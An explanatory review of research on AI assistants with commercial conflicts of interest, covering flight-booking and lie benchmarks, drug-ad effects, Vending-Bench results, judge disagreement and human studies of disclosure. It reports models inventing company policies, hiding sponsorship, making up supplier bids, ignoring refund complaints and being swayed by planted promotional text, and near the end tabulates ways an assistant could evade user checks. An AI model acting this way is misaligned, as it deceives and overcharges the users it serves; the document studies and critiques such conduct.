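| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0–2% | 0–2% |
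| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–16% | 86–88% |
| Grok 4.3 | 22–26% | 83–86% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36–39% | 84–88% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52–54% | 86–87% |
| Average of all 18 models | 24–25% | About 69% |

The most common lie was an invented company policy, such as a rule against refunds on opened packages. Language models therefore do sometimes state false facts, although they stated none when recommending flights. The results also show that some models can resist both the incentive and the order.

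Models lied about as often to trusting customers as to distrustful ones, but the lies worked more often on trusting customers. Among the 11 models that lied most, lies told under a business goal succeeded about 58 per cent of the time with trusting customers and 18 per cent with distrustful ones. The customers were programs, and their designers had decided how trust would affect their willingness to check a claim, so we can't infer from these figures how people would fare. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), a study of simulated shopping agents, warns that simulated users aren't reliable stand-ins for people.

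### Are the models just following instructions?

The flight experiment may have measured obedience, since the operator asked the model to favour certain airlines and it did. Wu and colleagues point out that their prompt was only a suggestion, so a model that declined it wasn't disobeying. But models that followed the suggestion may still have been trying to oblige the operator.

KnownLieBench more clearly separates lying on instruction from lying to meet a business goal. Gemini 2.5 Flash lied to most customers when told to, but to few when it had only a business goal, so the first result would have been a poor guide to the second. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of cases when it wasn't told to.

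Models also respond to advertising when nobody asks them to favour a product. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a test of 12 models on 33 clinical cases written by physicians. Models chose a drug 47.6 per cent of the time when a clearly labelled ad for it came before the case, and 35 per cent of the time without the ad. According to *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), a French summary of the study, the ad described the drug but didn't ask the model to recommend it. The three Gemini models shifted by more than 20 points, and OpenAI's models by 3 to 18. The three most advanced Claude models showed no clear change.

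These models had no payoff, so the study isn't evidence that they side with advertisers. They may have treated the ad as information about the drug. When they explained their choices freely, answers that picked the advertised drug repeated 53 per cent of the ad's arguments, compared with 19 per cent for other answers. Only 30 per cent of answers mentioned the ad. The ad shifted models between acceptable treatments but didn't lead them to recommend unsuitable ones, so its influence is hard to spot in any single answer.

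Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, give another reason to think that models respond more to what an operator asks for than to what the operator stands to gain. They tested six models in six kinds of task and varied the incentive in each. When the prompt only put more emphasis on a goal the model already had, such as making a sale, the model's behaviour hardly changed. This fits the flat response to commissions in the flight experiment.

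A penalty in the game's rules had a much larger effect. In a bargaining task, two copies of a model divided 100 tokens in proportion to how much each claimed to value them, so each could gain by overstating. When Zaman and colleagues set the penalty for overstating high enough that lying could never raise a model's payoff, the five models that reason before answering almost stopped lying. Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't reason first, lied about as much as before. Kartik's theory of lying costs may therefore describe some models fairly well, if the penalty is part of the model's own payoff.

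The traveller pays for the more expensive flight whether the assistant was pursuing the operator's profit or just following the operator's instructions. The reason matters more to whoever has to fix the problem. If models mostly do what operators ask, rules about what operators may ask will help. If a business goal alone is enough to make a model lie, as it was for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the developer has to change the model or the operator has to choose another one. In KnownLieBench's training experiments on a few small models, training for honesty reduced lying, while training to favour the company didn't clearly increase it.

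*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) evaluated and fine-tuned models as bargaining agents and found strategic deception. It warns that agents trained by companies to maximise financial gain may also deceive.

### Does behaviour on one task predict behaviour on another?

Most of Wu and colleagues' results come from one invented booking site, where price was the only important difference between the flights. Even within the paper, models behaved differently from task to task. GPT-5.1 promoted payday lenders in most answers but never promoted the sponsored study services to users who asked for help with a maths problem. Claude 4.5 Opus did the opposite, mentioning the study services in a quarter of its answers.

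Zaman and colleagues tested this with a sales task in which a model had a product's full specification, including its known defects, and answered five factual questions from a buyer. The product had the most effect on the answers, with models giving more misleading or false ones when the truth would have lost them the sale, as with a defective item, than when the prompt encouraged them to be selfish.

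When the prompt permitted manipulation, how manipulative a model was in one task had little to do with how manipulative it was in another. Rankings of the six models in five of the tasks had an average correlation of only 0.055, and the model that was most manipulative in a debate was the least manipulative in sales. With only six models, any single correlation could easily be due to chance, but these results show no strong general trait of honesty that would let a user trust a model about flights because it had been candid about cars.

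*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) found no sign that agents with falling revenue sent misleading messages more often in a long simulation. But the estimate was very imprecise. These agents' odds of misleading someone could have been anywhere from about a quarter of the other agents' odds to more than double them.

### How much depends on the judge?

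Tens of thousands of answers are too many to read by hand, so researchers usually have a language model classify them. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o. *Just Ask for a Table* gave three judges the same 1,000 answers from each experiment and got very different totals.

| Judge | Answers recommending the sponsored flight | Answers bringing it up but hiding the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47% | 33% |
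| GPT-4o mini | 71% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 65% | 5% |

Models often recommend the sponsored flight whichever of these judges is used, and GPT-4o is the strictest of them. The finding about concealment is much less certain because it depends heavily on the judge. Among answers that mentioned the sponsored flight, GPT-4o classified nearly four in five as hiding the sponsorship, while gpt-oss-120b classified about one in nine that way. The judges may disagree about whether a phrase such as "our partner airline" counts as disclosure. The 65 per cent figure in the original study is therefore best read as GPT-4o's judgment on an unclear question.

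Small technical choices can affect the results just as much. In an early version of the replication, the judge also received the models' private reasoning, which repeated the system prompt's heading about sponsors. It therefore classified the sponsorship as disclosed, and the measured concealment rate was 3 per cent.

Some of the other evidence avoids the problem. Zaman and colleagues scored their tasks with fixed rules, such as comparing a seller's answer with the product's specification. Hasani Balyani and colleagues could compare the number in each message with the true one. KnownLieBench requires an exact quotation, which stops the judge from inventing a lie, although the judge can still misread a real sentence.

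### Newer models with a business to run

Most tests of models from the second half of 2026 have them run a whole business, which makes the results harder to compare with the flight experiment. The best known is Vending-Bench, a simulation by the AI safety testing company Andon Labs in which models run vending machines for a year. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with a record average balance of $11,182. It made up supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. GPT-5.6 Sol, competing in the same simulation, proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

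Newer models aren't reliably more honest. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price, and that Claude Opus 4.8 had largely stopped using such tactics. Opus 4.8 was also one of the most honest models in KnownLieBench. So a good result for one version is weak evidence about the next, even when both come from the same developer.

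Lying to a supplier in a negotiation is different from lying to a user who has asked for advice, and a model may treat a simulated business as a game in which bluffing is fair. The ignored refund complaints are more worrying for users, because those customers were in much the same position as the customers in KnownLieBench.

All of this evidence comes from prompts that researchers wrote. *TourMart* (2026), which proposes a way to audit travel assistants, notes that no platform publishes a measure of how far its assistant steers customers against their interests. Platforms run experiments on their assistants, but these usually compare how many people book, so a booking counts as a success whether the assistant helped the traveller find the right flight or sold her the wrong one.

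## Do users notice a conflict of interest, and what helps them?

If a booking site counts every sale as a success, the traveller has to guard against misleading advice herself. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that humans evolved mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from one another. In their account, a reliable informant must be both competent (she knows the truth) and benevolent (she intends to share it). People can judge both qualities separately for each topic. For example, an expert on Japanese prints is usually worth listening to, but less so about a print she is trying to sell you.

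Vigilance in this sense is compatible with trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking through a crowd, where pedestrians rarely worry about collisions but track where others are heading and pay closer attention when somebody behaves oddly. They are partly replying to defenders of default trust such as Burge, and they argue that someone who never watches for reasons to doubt is unlikely to recognise one.

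Three-year-olds already prefer information from people who are kind and who have been right before, and four-year-olds can predict that a dishonest person will say something false. But even trained adults are bad at detecting lies from a speaker's manner, so knowing what the speaker stands to gain matters.

People can become warier of a machine's words when they know a machine wrote them. *Trust in times of AI* (Bogliacino, Buonanno and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which one player could promise to treat another fairly. Players made more promises when they could send ones written by ChatGPT and their partners knew this, but the partners trusted the AI-written promises less.

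### When advisers admit to a conflict

Disclosing an adviser's interests made matters worse for listeners in an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the design in detail. The 147 participants, all students, were either advisers or listeners, and the listeners estimated the value of six jars of coins. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Listeners read an adviser's suggestion and then saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away.

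Listeners estimated how much money was in jars, which held $18.16 on average, and always earned more for accurate estimates. Some advisers also earned more when the listener's estimate was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high. With some of these conflicted advisers, the listener could read how the adviser was paid in large type below the suggestion.

| Average | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high estimates, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high estimates, disclosed |
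|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Listener's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of listener's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Listener's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers with a conflict of interest exaggerated about twice as much when listeners knew about the conflict. Listeners discounted the advice a little more, but not enough to offset the added exaggeration. Disclosure raised the advisers' average suggestion by $4, while the gap between their suggestions and the listeners' estimates grew by less than $2.50.

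Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined two reasons why advisers might give more biased advice after disclosing a conflict of interest. One is strategic, because an adviser who expects the listener to discount a figure inflates it further. The other is moral, because an adviser may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

People may also find it hard to disregard a number once they have seen it. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a figure that was 50 per cent too high or too low. Some learned that the figure came from someone who wanted them to answer too high or too low. The students' answers still shifted towards the figures, and the warnings made no significant difference.

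Most participants in the coin experiment undervalued the jars, so an exaggerated suggestion was often closer to the truth than an honest one, and discounting it could make the listener's estimate worse. With disclosure, listeners' estimates averaged almost exactly the right amount, although individual estimates were further off than without it. Cain and colleagues therefore ran a second study, in which 261 people advised on or estimated house prices. Listeners had more information and kept the same adviser for four rounds. Conflicted advisers suggested $236,137 on average without disclosure and $255,394 with it, compared with about $204,500 from advisers who gained from accuracy.

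Sunita Sah repeated this work in 2019, according to *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications. She again found that disclosure made advice more biased, but found little or no sign that listeners became less accurate or discounted the advice more. The evidence that disclosure can worsen advice is therefore stronger than the evidence that it leaves listeners worse off.

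Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make advice harder to refuse. *The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports six experiments in which disclosure could lower people's trust in advice but increase the pressure to follow it, because they felt obliged to serve the adviser's interests. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) reports that people also worried that refusing would look like an accusation. Users may feel less of this pressure with a machine, unless they think of it as a friend.

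Disclosure may do more good when advisers can avoid the conflict. Medical Xpress (2014) reports that Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers turned down conflicts so they would have nothing to disclose. A disclosure rule for AI assistants might similarly lead some companies to refuse sponsors, even if users ignored the disclosures. But Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, warn against relying on the more encouraging laboratory results, arguing that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose.

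### Advertisements inside the answer

An advertisement in a chatbot's answer is easy to mistake for ordinary advice. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked products into its answers and had 179 people use it for tasks such as planning meals and writing cover letters. Some got a version without ads, some got unlabelled ads, and others got ads marked by a blue "Sponsored" link in the corner of the answer. Each version ran on either GPT-4o or GPT-3.5.

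Between 67 and 88 per cent of the people shown ads noticed products or brands, depending on the version, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant assumed the chatbot had mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy. Others mistook advertisers' links for sources. About half of those shown the "Sponsored" link never noticed it, and only a handful clicked it.

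Participants rated GPT-4o as more credible and helpful when its answers contained unlabelled ads than when they contained none. Labelling the ads lowered these ratings, though not to the level of the ad-free version. Each of the six groups had only about 30 people, so small differences could be due to chance. When asked about advertising, many participants called it manipulative or intrusive, so they might have objected to the answers they liked if they had known those answers contained ads. A developer that trained a model on such ratings would get no signal to remove the ads.

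Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured what people chose as well as what they noticed. They had 2,012 regular e-book readers each pick a book from a real catalogue. They randomly designated a fifth of the books on display as sponsored. Some participants used a search page, while others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured.

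| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22% | 3% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first | 27% | 4% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61% | 18% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 56% | 35% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 41% | 10% |

(People who noticed no bias scored zero for accuracy.)

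Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself, but telling the chatbot to persuade made a large one. The warning and labels lowered the share of people who chose a sponsored book by less than six points, which could be due to chance. With about 400 people in each group, the true reduction could be as large as 12 points or so, but it is unlikely to be much larger. (The unlabelled version ran in January and the labelled one in February, so this comparison is also slightly weaker than one within a single experiment.)

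Unlike Cain's human advisers, the models didn't push harder when people knew about the sponsorship. They used much the same tactics with and without labels, except that they sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. The tactics most closely associated with success were adding caveats about rival books and giving those books flat, perfunctory descriptions. They rarely made outright false claims.

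This experiment measured influence rather than harm. The sponsored books were no worse than the others on average, and people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were about as likely as other participants to keep their book when offered $1 instead. A sponsor with an overpriced product could harm users more with the same tactics.

Neither experiment used a commercial advertising product. ChatGPT puts its ads in a labelled space apart from the answer, whereas in the bookshop experiment the model that gave the advice also argued for the sponsored books. Emma Lurie and colleagues audited ChatGPT's real ads, but they used simulated accounts, so the audit couldn't show whether people recognise the ads. If OpenAI keeps its answers independent, its ordinary ads should work more like the sponsored books that simply came first, which had little effect. Sponsored Agents, which speak for a seller,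 are closer to the chatbot that Salvi and colleagues told to persuade.

### Assistants that read sellers' claims

An assistant also receives claims from people whose incentives differ from the user's. When a traveller asks it to find a hotel, it reads descriptions by people who want to fill their rooms, and the traveller depends on it to allow for their bias.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested whether language models do this. They compared models with an ideal listener, who assumes that a speaker chooses what to recommend by weighing two gains:

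value to speaker = *λ* × (listener's gain) + (1 − *λ*) × (speaker's own gain)

Here *λ* measures benevolence, from 0 for a purely selfish speaker to 1 for a purely altruistic one. Suppose a bad investment would cost the listener $200 and earn the speaker a $1,000 commission. For a speaker with *λ* = 0.9, recommending it is worth −180 + 100 = −80, so he would not recommend it. With *λ* = 0.5, it is worth −100 + 500 = 400, so he would. The ideal listener can therefore learn more from the first speaker's recommendation, even though both would earn the same commission.

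Wu and colleagues gave models short written scenarios about finance, property and medicine. In each, the model received a recommendation from someone who could be anyone from a stranger to a loved one and who stood to gain between nothing and a large sum. The models rated how trustworthy the person was, how attractive the incentive was and how good the recommended option seemed. The researchers then checked whether the last rating followed from the first two, as it would for the ideal listener. The correlation with the ideal listener's rating was 0.91 for GPT-4o and 0.85 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models that reason before answering did worse, with OpenAI's o1 at 0.71 and DeepSeek-R1 at 0.33. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.79 when it was choosing for itself but −0.14 when it was advising a user, as assistants usually do.

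The models did much worse with real advertising. They read transcripts of 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed, and rated the product, the channel's trustworthiness and how much the channel gained from the deal. The correlations ranged from about −0.01 to 0.19. Adding a sentence that asked the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised all of them, but the highest was only 0.31. Longer transcripts tended to give worse results, perhaps because they contained more to distract the models.

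The models may have scored low without believing the ads. All these channels had sponsors, so their motives probably varied less than those in the written scenarios, which would lower the correlation even for a careful listener. The models may also have responded to what the transcripts said about the products. But they evidently didn't apply the simple rule they had followed in the scenarios. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current assistants.

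Newer evidence suggests that models can also react too strongly. *The Injection Paradox* (2026) tested the effect of planting text that promotes a brand in the material models read. The planted text made a smaller model recommend the brand more often, but it mostly made larger models recommend it less.

### Asking for a table

Users have an easy defence that worked well in one test. *Just Ask for a Table* repeated the experiment with two flights and added one of four short requests to the user's message. The table shows how often models still recommended the expensive sponsored flight.

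| What the user added | Ten open-weight models | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

When the user made the last request, GPT-4o's sponsored recommendations fell to zero, while an operator's instruction in the system prompt to consider only the customer reduced them from 45 to 26 per cent.

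But the most effective request asked for both a table and the cheapest acceptable flight, and the table may have mattered less. Asking for the cheapest acceptable flight worked nearly as well without a table, and no request asked for a table alone. Asking for the cheapest option also suits flights better than hotels or insurance, where the cheapest is often not the best. For those, the user has to say what matters to her, such as a quiet room or a low excess, so that the assistant has less freedom to choose a standard that favours the sponsor.

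The test was also easy because both flights were already in the user's message, so the model couldn't leave the cheaper one out. If a real booking site gives its assistant only sponsored flights, the assistant can produce an accurate table, pick the cheapest flight in it, and still miss a cheaper one elsewhere.

### Other questions, and what happens when the assistant adapts

The most obvious question to ask an assistant is whether it is paid to advertise, but a "no" is weak evidence, for the same reasons as "I have no sponsor". About 18 people in the experiment by Tang and colleagues asked the chatbot about its advertising. One complained that it had denied being paid to advertise and had tried to mislead with something "technically true". A "yes" is more useful because the user then knows which recommendation to question. But it may not be enough to protect them, since most people in the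 bookshop study still chose a sponsored book after a warning.

She could also ask for the case against the recommendation. None of the four requests in *Just Ask for a Table* did this, but the bookshop results suggest how to word it. The persuasive models worked mainly by neglecting the alternatives, so "What are the best reasons to choose the other flight?" may reveal more than "What is wrong with this one?" An assistant can answer the question about drawbacks with a harmless one, such as that seats sell out quickly. It can also give weak reasons for choosing the other flight, but she can ask for details she can check, such as the price and the length of the connection.

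Checking an assistant's claims works best when the user checks the one that did most to persuade her. A traveller who confirms that the recommended flight leaves at 9.40 learns almost nothing about bias, because an assistant can favour a sponsor while getting every detail right. She would do better to search for the same route on another site and see whether the assistant missed a cheaper flight, since the claim that most persuaded her was that she had no better option.

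In the experiments, nobody tried to make these requests fail. If the requests started to cost an operator sales, new instructions or further training could make most of them less useful.

| What the user does | How the assistant could adapt |
|---|---|
| Asks who pays | Deny it, or give a true but misleading answer |
| Tells it to disregard sponsors | Put the operator's instructions first |
| Asks for a table | Leave out rivals, or add columns that flatter the sponsor |
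| Asks for the cheapest acceptable option | Call the cheaper one unacceptable |
| Asks for the case against | Offer trivial drawbacks |
| Searches elsewhere for a better option | Little, unless it can discourage her from looking |

The situation in the second row already happens to some extent. One of the open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b, still recommended the sponsored flight 13 per cent of the time after users told it to disregard instructions to favour sponsors.

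Searching elsewhere is harder to defeat because the operator doesn't control what the user finds. It also makes the table more useful. If she asks the assistant for every flight and then finds a cheaper one elsewhere, she learns that the table was incomplete as well as that a lower fare exists. The search helps less if the other site has the same sponsor, or if she can't judge quality until after paying.

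Comparing products also can't protect someone from a product she shouldn't buy at all. The four requests were tried only on flights, not on the user in financial trouble. A table of payday lenders could help her find the cheapest one when she would be better off not borrowing from any of them. She would need to ask someone who doesn't earn money from loans what else she could do about the debt.
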